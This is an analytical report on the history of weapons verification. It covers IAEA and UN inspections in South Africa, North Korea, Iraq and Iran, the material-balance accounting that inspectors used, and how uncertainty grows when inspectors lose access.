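### Checking bombs that no longer existed

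After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors also had to confirm that South Africa had dismantled its weapons. Most of the programme's documents were gone, because de Klerk had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993 and staff had finished on 23 March, the day before his speech.

Enough records and parts survived for a partial check. Armscor still had its records of removing the highly enriched uranium, and inspectors compared them with the AEC's accounts. They concluded that all the uranium the AEC had supplied for weapons had come back. Armscor had also kept logbooks showing which numbered parts went into each weapon, handwritten lists of the parts it had dismantled, and some of the damaged parts. Perricos told PNNL that he and a Norwegian colleague, who could understand the Afrikaans, spent about four days in a vault comparing the parts with the logbooks and lists. The numbers on the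 surviving parts matched the records.

The reconstruction had gaps. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the experimental models or of the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test. Staff had also not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. South Africa barred questions about its foreign suppliers and about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. The inspection did not cover its secret biological weapons programme.

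Only one IAEA employee, Robert Kelley, had the security clearance to examine the weapon designs. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) describes Armscor's removal of the uranium, which an independent auditor watched, as careful and well documented, but the destruction of the other parts as haphazard. Workers cut up the gun barrels but put some other components in storage.

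Kelley also writes that the weapons stayed intact, apart from their uranium, until 1993, in case the government wanted to revive the programme. Stumpf, however, describes the dismantling as essentially complete by June 1991. If Kelley is right, South Africa still had these weapons, without their uranium, for about twenty months while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inspectors' one surprise came from a metal fragment they picked up at an explosives test site near Potchefstroom. A laboratory found a trace of highly enriched uranium on it, though South Africa had never reported using any there. The inspectors questioned their hosts without revealing what they had found. The hosts said workers had shaped the metal on the same lathes as the bomb cores, which Kelley accepted as an adequate explanation.

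Kelley concludes that everything South Africa declared about its weapons was true "as far as could be determined". South Africa had already dismantled the weapons, however, so the inspectors could not watch the process and had to rely on what he calls "circumstantial secondary data". They could show that the uranium, logbooks and leftover parts were all consistent with six finished devices and an unfinished seventh, but Perricos conceded that they could not rule out hidden copies of the designs.

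Nobody can repeat the check now. When the inspectors had finished with the remaining weapon records, they burned them in the desert so that no one could use them to build a bomb. The IAEA kept its own notes and photographs in Vienna but later lost most of them. Some of the lost material turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed it in 2009.

### Why the file stayed open until 2010

The inspectors settled the main questions in less than two years, but the IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion about South Africa until its safeguards statement for 2010. Much of the delay was procedural rather than due to suspicion. The conclusion requires an additional protocol, which South Africa did not adopt until 2002, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

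Much of the accounting also remained unfinished. In 1993 the inspectors still had not explained the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant. They had treated it as less urgent because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Kelley dates the official verification of South Africa's first inventory to 1995. Uranium had also collected in filters and other waste, and thousands of drums of this waste stood on a hillside among cobras and pythons. Inspectors wanted a random sample to estimate how much uranium the drums held, which could mean reaching the last drum in the last row. Work on some of the highly enriched waste continued until 2012, two years after the broader conclusion. Kelley regards this as a bookkeeping problem and not a sign that the weapons programme might return.

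The IAEA watched for signs that South Africa was restarting the programme. South Africa had passed the programme's machine tools to other industries, and inspectors visited until 2004 to check that nobody was using the tools for weapons. They also continued to monitor the uranium, because South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of it for peaceful use. A state with its workshops ready could turn such metal into bomb parts within days, so reconstructing past production did not protect against a new programme.

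### Cooperation and luck

South African officials let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, and in 1993 they added a standing invitation to return. Perricos considered access the most important part of the exercise. But when officials let inspectors into the building at Vastrap in 1992, they concealed its purpose. Until de Klerk's speech, South Africa cooperated over its uranium but hid its past weapons programme. The inspectors could still check how much uranium there was, because they did not need to know what it was for.

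The inspectors would have found it harder to do without the logbooks. If the AEC had thrown them away after five years, as it was entitled to, the inspectors who arrived in 1991 would have had records only from about 1986 onward. For the earlier years, they would have had to rely on estimates from the tails, which had an enormous margin of error. However much access South Africa gave them, they would then have struggled to tell whether it was being honest or had hidden several bombs' worth of uranium.

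Even so, the tails were still in their cylinders, and technicians could have reduced the doubt by mixing the contents and measuring them properly. The ratio of uranium-235 to a lighter isotope, uranium-234, can also indicate whether a batch of tails came from making reactor fuel or weapons material. Such measurements work best for a small programme with one plant and a known source of feed, which is what South Africa had. Without the surviving records, the inspectors would probably have needed years more work, but they might still have been able to reconstruct past production.

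The small size of South Africa's programme made verification easier. In a much larger programme, the same percentage error in the tails could conceal enough uranium for hundreds of weapons. Kelley expects that checking countries with larger nuclear industries and longer weapons programmes could take decades.

### North Korea's plutonium

The IAEA had already tried to check whether North Korea's declaration was complete. In May 1992 North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon where the separation had taken place.

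A laboratory can calculate when plutonium was separated by comparing the amounts of two isotopes in it, plutonium-241 and americium-241. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the accumulated americium, which then starts to build up again. If North Korea's account had been true, all the samples should have dated to 1990, but they dated to 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also had different mixtures of isotopes, so they could not all have come from the same batch of fuel.

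This was much stronger evidence against North Korea's declaration than the missing uranium-235 had been against South Africa's. Poor measurement of the tails could easily explain a gap of 100 kilograms, but it is hard to see how a measurement error could make one separation look like three. The samples did not show whether North Korea had left out grams or kilograms of plutonium.

To find out, the inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected that North Korea had stored waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, saying that these were military sites. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, a power it has under safeguards agreements but has almost never used, and North Korea refused that too. On 12 March 1993, twelve days before de Klerk's speech, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa had responded to its discrepancy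 by handing over thousands more records, and the gap had narrowed. In North Korea, the inspectors knew that the declaration was false but could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

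## Looking for undeclared sites: Iraq in 1991, the safeguards reform and Iran

Before 1991, inspectors did not know that Iraq's undeclared nuclear plants existed, whereas in South Africa and North Korea they knew which plants had made the nuclear material and had to work out how much they had made. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq kept the fuel for its research reactors, and found the declared material in order. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* says that many people took this as an all-clear for the whole country.

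Iraq was meanwhile building a separate, secret nuclear industry. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5–10 billion. Kay led two of the inspections that uncovered it.

Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that such agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so a state is not allowed to choose which uranium to declare. In practice, however, inspectors checked the material that the state had declared, and Iraq had not declared its secret factories.

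Their checks at Tuwaitha also had gaps. According to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from the time, Iraq had secretly made a minute amount of plutonium at a safeguarded reactor there. The amount was far below the roughly 8 kilograms that the IAEA designs its routine checks to detect.

### What the inspectors found in 1991

The ceasefire after the Gulf War gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that Iraqi officials readily showed the first team the pits it asked about and helped it verify the material. But in June 1991 Iraq denied the second team, led by Kay, access to sites it wanted to see.

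On 28 June, the team saw a convoy of lorries leaving a military compound near Falluja with large pieces of equipment. The inspectors drove after it and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots into the air. The lorries got away, but the photographs showed parts of calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. On 7 July, Iraq began to declare its enrichment work.

A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. The United States had used this method, called electromagnetic separation, in the Second World War but abandoned it because it was slow and needed huge amounts of electricity. Most experts therefore expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas.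 Iraq was working on both methods and studying a third. Anyone watching only for purchases of centrifuge parts could have missed the calutrons.

From the photographs alone, the inspectors could conclude that Iraq had enrichment equipment and was trying hard to hide it. They could not tell how much uranium the machines had enriched, or whether the uranium was for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium if they declare it.

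The inspectors also took samples, and a United Nations report published in late 1991 records uranium enriched to 93% in samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha. France had supplied Iraq with highly enriched reactor fuel, but the uranium in the samples had a different mixture of isotopes from French uranium. This was evidence that weapons-grade uranium from some other source had been there, but it did not show who had made it, when, or how much there had been. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq's electromagnetic factory was still 18 to 30 months from producing enough uranium for a bomb, although the laboratory results alone might have suggested that Iraq was already making uranium for bombs.

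The clearest evidence of Iraq's purpose was in documents. In September 1991, American intelligence led inspectors under Kay to a building where they found papers about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi guards would not let them leave the car park with the papers, and the inspectors refused to leave without them. The standoff lasted days, until the Security Council issued an ultimatum and Iraq gave way. On another occasion, according to New Lines Magazine, an inspector who was ill, or pretending to be, went home with key documents hidden under his shirt.

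The documents showed the inspectors that Iraq had been trying to build a weapon. But documents can describe plans that nobody carried out, so the inspectors still needed equipment and samples to find out how far the work had gone. The seized papers were also far from complete. Although the inspectors had the right to go anywhere, for four years they missed more than 500,000 further pages, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. Iraq handed these over in 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, as the Institute for Science and International Security recounts.

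Iraq's efforts to hide its nuclear material from the inspectors also made the material harder to account for later. Iraq had scattered several hundred tonnes of it around the country so hastily that its records were incomplete.

### A power the IAEA rarely used

The IAEA had always had the formal right to look beyond declared sites. If it considers a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection to obtain more information or visit places that routine inspections don't cover. Kelley argues that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by not using it for about fifty years, apart from two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation and can cause a major crisis. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which the state can present as voluntary.

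The power to demand a visit would probably not have exposed Iraq's weapons programme anyway. To use it, the IAEA has to know where it wants to go and have grounds for asking, and before the war its inspectors were not looking for undeclared sites.

The discoveries in Iraq, and soon afterwards in North Korea, changed how the IAEA understood its job. Former officials told PNNL that staff came up with the phrase "correctness and completeness" at meetings in the office of Hans Blix, then the director general, after debating whether a correct declaration was by definition complete and deciding that it was not.

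### Swipes, declarations and access

One new method was environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect swipes, soil, water or air and have them analysed for traces of prohibited work. Processing uranium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and machinery and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. If an operator says that a plant has never enriched uranium above 5%, but a swipe from the plant contains particles enriched to 20%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

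Uranium particles in a swipe sample may have an innocent explanation, because particles travel on shoes and second-hand equipment. The metal fragment from Potchefstroom in South Africa had probably picked up its uranium from a shared lathe. A clean swipe is not conclusive either, since the inspector may have wiped the wrong wall or the owner may have replaced the contaminated one. Swiping also works only if the inspector is in the right building.

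The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, lets inspectors visit more places and gives them more information for choosing where to go. It is a voluntary addition to a safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment and exports of specialised parts. It must also describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can normally visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working.

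Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at any other place they name. Their right of access is limited, because a state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

If Iraq had been under these rules in the 1980s, it would have had to lie about much more, including its calutron workshops and several buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors could have compared those lies with export records from other countries. The protocol makes it harder for a state to keep a hidden programme consistent with everything else it reports, but inspectors still need a clue about where to look for undeclared factories.

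To find such clues, the IAEA began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts combine the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. They work out how the state could obtain enough material for a bomb and what signs they would expect from each method. Suppose a country declares no enrichment, but one of its companies buys special steel and its engineers publish papers on fast-spinning rotors. Each fact has many innocent explanations, but together they give the agency a reason to question the government and check its answers.

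### How the IAEA reaches a broader conclusion

The IAEA first has to establish that nobody diverted the state's declared nuclear material or used declared plants for undeclared production. It then evaluates the country as a whole and follows up on any questions or inconsistencies. If this leaves "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025), it can draw the broader conclusion. It has to draw that conclusion anew each year.

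The number of states with an Additional Protocol for which the IAEA has finished its evaluation is still 75. The others are waiting, but the wait is not an accusation, as South Africa's eight years showed. In 2024 another 31 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol, and for them the IAEA could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

When the IAEA reports "no indication" of undeclared work, it is describing what it found, without saying how likely it was to detect such work. In 1990 it had no indication of Iraq's calutrons. The phrase is stronger evidence today because the agency now looks for undeclared work, but how much stronger depends on the size of the country and the access inspectors had.

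### Iran: a closed file and new traces

The IAEA investigated Iran's nuclear work from 2002, when Iran's secret plants became public, until 2015. In December of that year, it reported that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It had found signs of some later work but no credible indications of any after 2009. Its board then closed the inquiry as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol.

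After the file was closed, the IAEA began a new major investigation, which *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates to 2019. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors used their rights under the protocol to visit three undeclared places, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each.

Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told the board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or had given answers that were not technically credible. He said Iran had also tried to clean up the three sites. The agency concluded that all three had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

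Environmental sampling worked here, since inspectors found traces of work more than 15 years old in places that Iran had tried to clean. The case is also a warning about closing investigations, because by 2015 the agency had investigated Iran for 13 years without settling what had happened at these sites. But old particles are poor evidence about current activity. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the agency had a strong case that Iran had broken its obligations in the past but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme.

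By then, inspectors could no longer make such visits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States had left the nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions. It also ended inspectors' access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. In June 2022, when the IAEA's board criticised Iran over the undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

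Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that all of Iran's known enrichment remained under safeguards until shortly before the strikes of June 2025. The agency therefore knew a lot about Iran's uranium but much less about how many centrifuges the country had.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged an inspection for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

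### How uncertainty grows without a violation

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where monitored items are, kept using cameras, seals and visits. If inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium and seal it, they can check a month later that the seal is intact and be confident that the uranium is still inside. If the seal is broken, or nobody can say where the cylinder has been, they can no longer rely on the old measurement to know what is in it.

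According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the other 8 were an estimate based partly on the plants' past operating records. At 60% enrichment, those 8 kilograms contain 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. The whole stock contains about 265 kilograms, more than ten significant quantities. The agency now cannot say how much uranium Iran has or where it is, so the amount in doubt has grown about fiftyfold, although no one has seen Iran misuse any of it.

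Inspectors may not be able to remove all of this doubt by going back. If they dug out the storage tunnels and found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain nearly one significant quantity of uranium-235. It might have leaked from damaged cylinders into the rubble, or somebody might have driven it away. In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan but could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

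The uncertainty about centrifuges increases every month. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran's workshops could secretly make 50 centrifuges a month. Between February 2021 and June 2026, they could have made anything from none to 3,200. New cameras would stop that range from widening but would not narrow it. For that, inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from logbooks and purchases of raw materials, as they did in South Africa, and would depend on Iran having kept honest records.

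### The position in late 2026

The June report lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran. The 2025 strikes left 13 of them undamaged, including three at the Bushehr nuclear power station, but during the period the report covers the agency could inspect only at Bushehr. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

The agency reported no improvement in its next reports. In the newest, from 13 November, it said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, but nobody from the IAEA has seen it. The agency also says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol again.

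Iran says the attacks on its nuclear sites prevent normal inspections. In February 2026, it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its security. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has said that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Najafi said holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran will accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

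*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They argue that safeguards are a legal obligation, and the IAEA agrees that no state can suspend them under any circumstances. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement before formally ending it in November in response to a new board resolution. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation.

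Iran's explanation is strongest for the bombed sites. Collapsed tunnels are dangerous, and after a second round of attacks Iran has good reason to fear that information about its surviving uranium could help someone bomb it. The explanation is much weaker for the undamaged facilities, and it cannot account for the access inspectors lost in 2021 and 2022, before the strikes. The Western governments are demanding access to uranium that inspectors were checking until the bombing began, and one of those governments took part in the bombing.

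On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both have a veto, voted against the resolution. In its November report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

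## Accounting for destroyed weapons: Iraq from 1991 to 2003

South Africa dismantled its bombs before inspectors arrived, but it kept the uranium and the factory's logbooks. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and it later said it had destroyed most of the records too. UN inspectors spent much of the next twelve years trying to work out what Iraq had disposed of in pits, furnaces and rivers.

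The Security Council's ceasefire resolution of 3 April 1991 told Iraq to declare all these weapons and let UNSCOM's inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared only some. The inspectors' last full account of their work, in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), describes how Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. According to Iraqi statements in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's military industry, gave the order in early July to destroy what Iraq had kept. His staff got rid of filled bombs and warheads, stocks of chemical and biological agents, ingredients for making more, and missiles and launchers. Iraq said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

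In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had withheld weapons and then destroyed them, but until 1995 it still denied ever having had a biological weapons programme.

### Why the truth was hard to confirm

Iraq said it had destroyed about 108 tonnes of missile engine parts and the tools for making them. UNSCOM dug at the sites where Iraq said it had blown up parts, but found far fewer than Iraq had listed. Iraq then said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and melted them in foundries.

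The inspectors gave up counting parts and weighed the metal instead. Iraq showed them 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes in total, 12 tonnes more than it claimed to have melted. The foundries had been melting other things at the same time, and only 24 of the ingots contained signs of engine parts. When the inspectors still could not account for everything, Iraq said it had thrown the missing items into rivers. In July 1998 UNSCOM recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the 2 tonnes Iraq said were there.

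All these explanations could have been true. But Iraq offered each new one only after the inspectors had judged the last one inadequate, and a government that still had the parts would have done the same.

Iraq's methods of destruction would have made its claims hard to verify even if it had been honest from the start. A melted engine part looks like any other lump of metal. A laboratory may be able to identify nerve agent years after it was poured onto the ground, from the chemicals it breaks down into, but cannot tell how much there was. UNSCOM ran into this problem when it sampled the places where Iraq said it had dumped the nerve agent VX.

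In February 2003 Iraq returned to a firing range at Al Azzizziyah, where it said it had blown up bombs filled with biological agents. By 3 March its workers had dug up eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that the excavation would resolve the issue. The biological bombs had the same base plates as a chemical version, and perhaps the same as the ordinary bomb that Iraq had copied. The inspectors also did not know how many biological bombs Iraq had made, so the excavation could establish a minimum number destroyed but not whether any were left.

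Inspectors lacked reliable records from 1991, and Iraq's later declarations were often wrong even about dates. Iraq first said that it had lost several mobile missile launchers in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, and finally, in 1997, that it had destroyed five of them in October 1991. The date mattered because if a launcher still existed in October, Iraq had chosen to keep it after the supposed clear-out in July.

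### A balance that nearly closed

UNSCOM's main tool was the material balance. For each type of weapon, inspectors tried to work out:

amount unexplained = amount made or imported − amount used − amount destroyed under supervision − amount Iraq had destroyed on its own, as far as they could confirm it

This worked well for the 819 long-range missiles, of the Scud type, that Iraq had imported.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
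|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for some |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for some |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for nearly all |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
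| Destroyed by Iraq alone, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 |
| Total | 819 | |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners said they were satisfied with the accounting for 817 of the 819 imported missiles. They had two advantages they lacked with most other weapons. The supplier had given them its delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers, so the total did not depend on Iraq's word. Missile engines also survive explosions well enough for a laboratory to identify them.

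Even so, the accounting for Iraq's missiles remained incomplete. Iraq listed seven missiles it had built itself among those destroyed, but nobody found any trace of them. UNSCOM could not find the remains of about 50 conventional warheads, or confirm that Iraq had destroyed more than 500 tonnes of a propellant that only the banned missiles used. UNMOVIC later reopened part of the accounting. Conetta notes that UNMOVIC considered the evidence too weak for 14 of the missiles that Iraq said it had used in tests.

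### The 6,526 bombs

The chemical weapons balance was much larger. Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had about 128,000 bombs, shells, rockets and warheads for chemical or biological agents, most of them empty. About 56,000 survived to be dealt with after the war. Iraq said that bombing had destroyed about 42,000 of the others and that it had destroyed nearly 30,000 itself. By Conetta's count, UNSCOM still could not confirm what had happened to 17,900 empty munitions and about 650 filled ones. Together these were about one-seventh of the declared total, but the filled ones alone were only about half of one per cent.

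All these figures start from what Iraq said it had left in 1991, which depended on how many weapons it had used against Iran in the 1980s. In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found an Iraqi document listing the chemical munitions used in that war. Iraqi officials took it out of the inspector's hands and refused to return it. When Iraq finally gave UNMOVIC a copy, the inspectors found that the air force had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs than Iraq had declared. The British Iraq Inquiry rounds the two totals to 13,000 used and 19,500 declared.

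A rough balance shows why this mattered. UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had made or bought over 30,000 bombs for chemical and biological agents. The balance here assumes that the true figure was 33,950 and leaves out smaller items, such as bombs that coalition aircraft destroyed.

| Aerial bombs | Using Iraq's declaration | Using the air force document |
|---|---|---|
| Made or bought (assumed) | 33,950 | 33,950 |
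| Dropped in the war with Iran | 19,500 | 13,000 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Empty bombs that Iraq said it destroyed itself | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mustard bombs that Iraq said it lost in a fire | 450 | 450 |
| Left over | 0 | 6,500 |

Nobody had seen the 6,500 extra bombs in the right-hand column, which were inferred from a document that gave a lower figure for bombs dropped in the war that ended in 1988. Iraq said the officer who compiled the document in 1995 did not have the records of three airbases, because those records had been destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. This would explain the whole gap only if the three bases had dropped about a third of all Iraq's chemical bombs. That is possible, and inspectors could have investigated it by interviewing pilots and ground crews. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and was still reviewing the explanation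 when the 2003 war began.

### What was still open in March 2003

UNMOVIC finished its list of open questions on 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion. It sorted about 100 issues into 29 groups and ended each group with suggestions for what Iraq could do to resolve it. These were some of the most important:

| Item | Iraq's account | What UNMOVIC could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Used about 19,500 against Iran | Whether it had used 6,526 of them |
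| Artillery shells filled with mustard, a blister agent | Lost about 550 after the Gulf War; in March 2003, blamed approximate figures | What happened to the 550 |
| R-400 bombs, for chemical or biological agents | Made 1,550 and destroyed those left after the war | The fate of at least 300 to 350 |
| VX | Made 3.9 tonnes, which spoiled, and destroyed it all | How much it destroyed, whether the VX would have kept, and where some of the ingredients went |
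| Anthrax | Made 8,445 litres and destroyed what was left in 1991 | Whether it made about 7,000 litres more, and whether about 10,000 litres still existed |

The mustard shells worried inspectors because mustard agent lasts for years. UNSCOM had tested similar shells after seven years and found the mustard still 94 to 97% pure.

Whether Iraq could have stored its VX depended largely on how it had made it. VX made by Iraq's simplest method stayed usable for only one to eight weeks, but Iraq had also made small amounts of purer VX by another method, which it might have been able to store. In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure how much VX it had poured away at the dump site. UNMOVIC replied that the question was whether the 1.5 tonnes made in 1990 had been good enough to store, not whether Iraq had dumped it. Even a successful measurement would have left some of the ingredients unaccounted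 for.

The case against Iraq was strongest on anthrax. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq held more biological agent during the Gulf War than it had declared. The inspectors calculated that Iraq's fermenters could have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen. UNMOVIC reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

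### "Unaccounted for" does not mean "exists"

In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview with Arms Control Today, Hans Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, recalled warning against treating "not accounted for" as "existing". Anthrax was the only case in which his team came close to saying that Iraq still had something, but Blix went through the evidence with the scientists and decided it was not compelling.

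An item is unaccounted for when inspectors cannot match two sets of figures. Iraq might have hidden the weapons, but it might also have fired them without recording it, destroyed them carelessly or counted them wrongly. Conetta doubted that Iraq could have produced the complete and consistent accounts that the inspectors wanted. He pointed out that even the Pentagon had chronic trouble accounting for its money and equipment in peacetime.

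Gaps in a state's weapons records are good evidence of hidden weapons only if they would be much less likely in a state with no hidden weapons. Suppose a state hiding weapons is certain to have such gaps, and a state that destroyed all its weapons hurriedly and without proper records has a 95% chance of having them. An observer who thought hidden weapons 50% likely should then raise that estimate to only 51% on learning of the gaps. Iraq's lies were better grounds for suspicion, because a state with no weapons left has less reason to lie. They were still far from proof, since many concerned weapons Iraq had already destroyed.

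The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and that reversing the burden would create a high risk of serious error. Putting the burden on Iraq was a reasonable rule for deciding whether to lift sanctions, but it meant that Iraq could fail to prove it had disarmed even if it had no weapons. Governments could easily mistake that failure for evidence that it was armed.

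### Monitoring, and four years without it

In the 1990s UNSCOM also monitored Iraqi industry. Iraq had to report regularly on its dual-use sites, including what they made, the materials they used and who worked there. Inspectors visited to check the reports, and a separate system of import checks covered dual-use goods sold to Iraq. The inspectors also sorted through the equipment of the old weapons programmes. At the project that had made missile engines, for example, they had two machines for shaping combustion chambers destroyed, put tags on seven specialised welding machines and released 16 ordinary ones for civilian use.

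UNMOVIC's favourable verdict on this monitoring is broadly right for the later 1990s, but the monitoring worked less well in the early years. When Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 revealed a large cache of documents, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had continued some banned activities while inspectors were monitoring it, and had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

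There were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq for almost four years after inspections ended in December 1998. During this time Iraq developed two missiles, the Al Samoud 2 and the Al Fatah, and tested them to 183 and 161 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. It imported about 380 engines for the Al Samoud 2 in breach of the UN arms embargo, and it repaired casting chambers for large rocket motors that UNSCOM had disabled.

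UNMOVIC found no banned chemical or biological work from these years. It still regarded four years as a long time, since Iraq had once built most of its main chemical weapons plant in about three. The inspectors also had less information than UNSCOM had on missiles and chemical weapons in 1991. They could compare Iraq's declarations for the years before 1998 with what they found, but Iraq declared no banned activity for the years since, so they had no declared items to account for and had to search for evidence.

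### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. By the end of February 2003, they had carried out more than 550 of their eventual 731 inspections, at about 350 sites, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The sites included factories, ammunition depots, universities, private houses and presidential sites, and 44 were new to UN inspectors. The inspectors gave no notice, got in promptly in virtually every case, and never saw convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew they were coming. In late February, UNMOVIC had only 84 inspectors in the country, supported by helicopters and surveillance aircraft.

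The inspectors found little. At a depot southwest of Baghdad they found 12 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. Iraq then found four more elsewhere, and inspectors found another two. One warhead contained liquid that was mostly water. UNMOVIC collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results from those it had analysed were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Ground-penetrating radar revealed no underground weapons plants.

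The inspectors' most important find was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared. A panel of outside experts concluded that it could fly further than 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq began on 1 March and had destroyed about 65 when the inspections ended.

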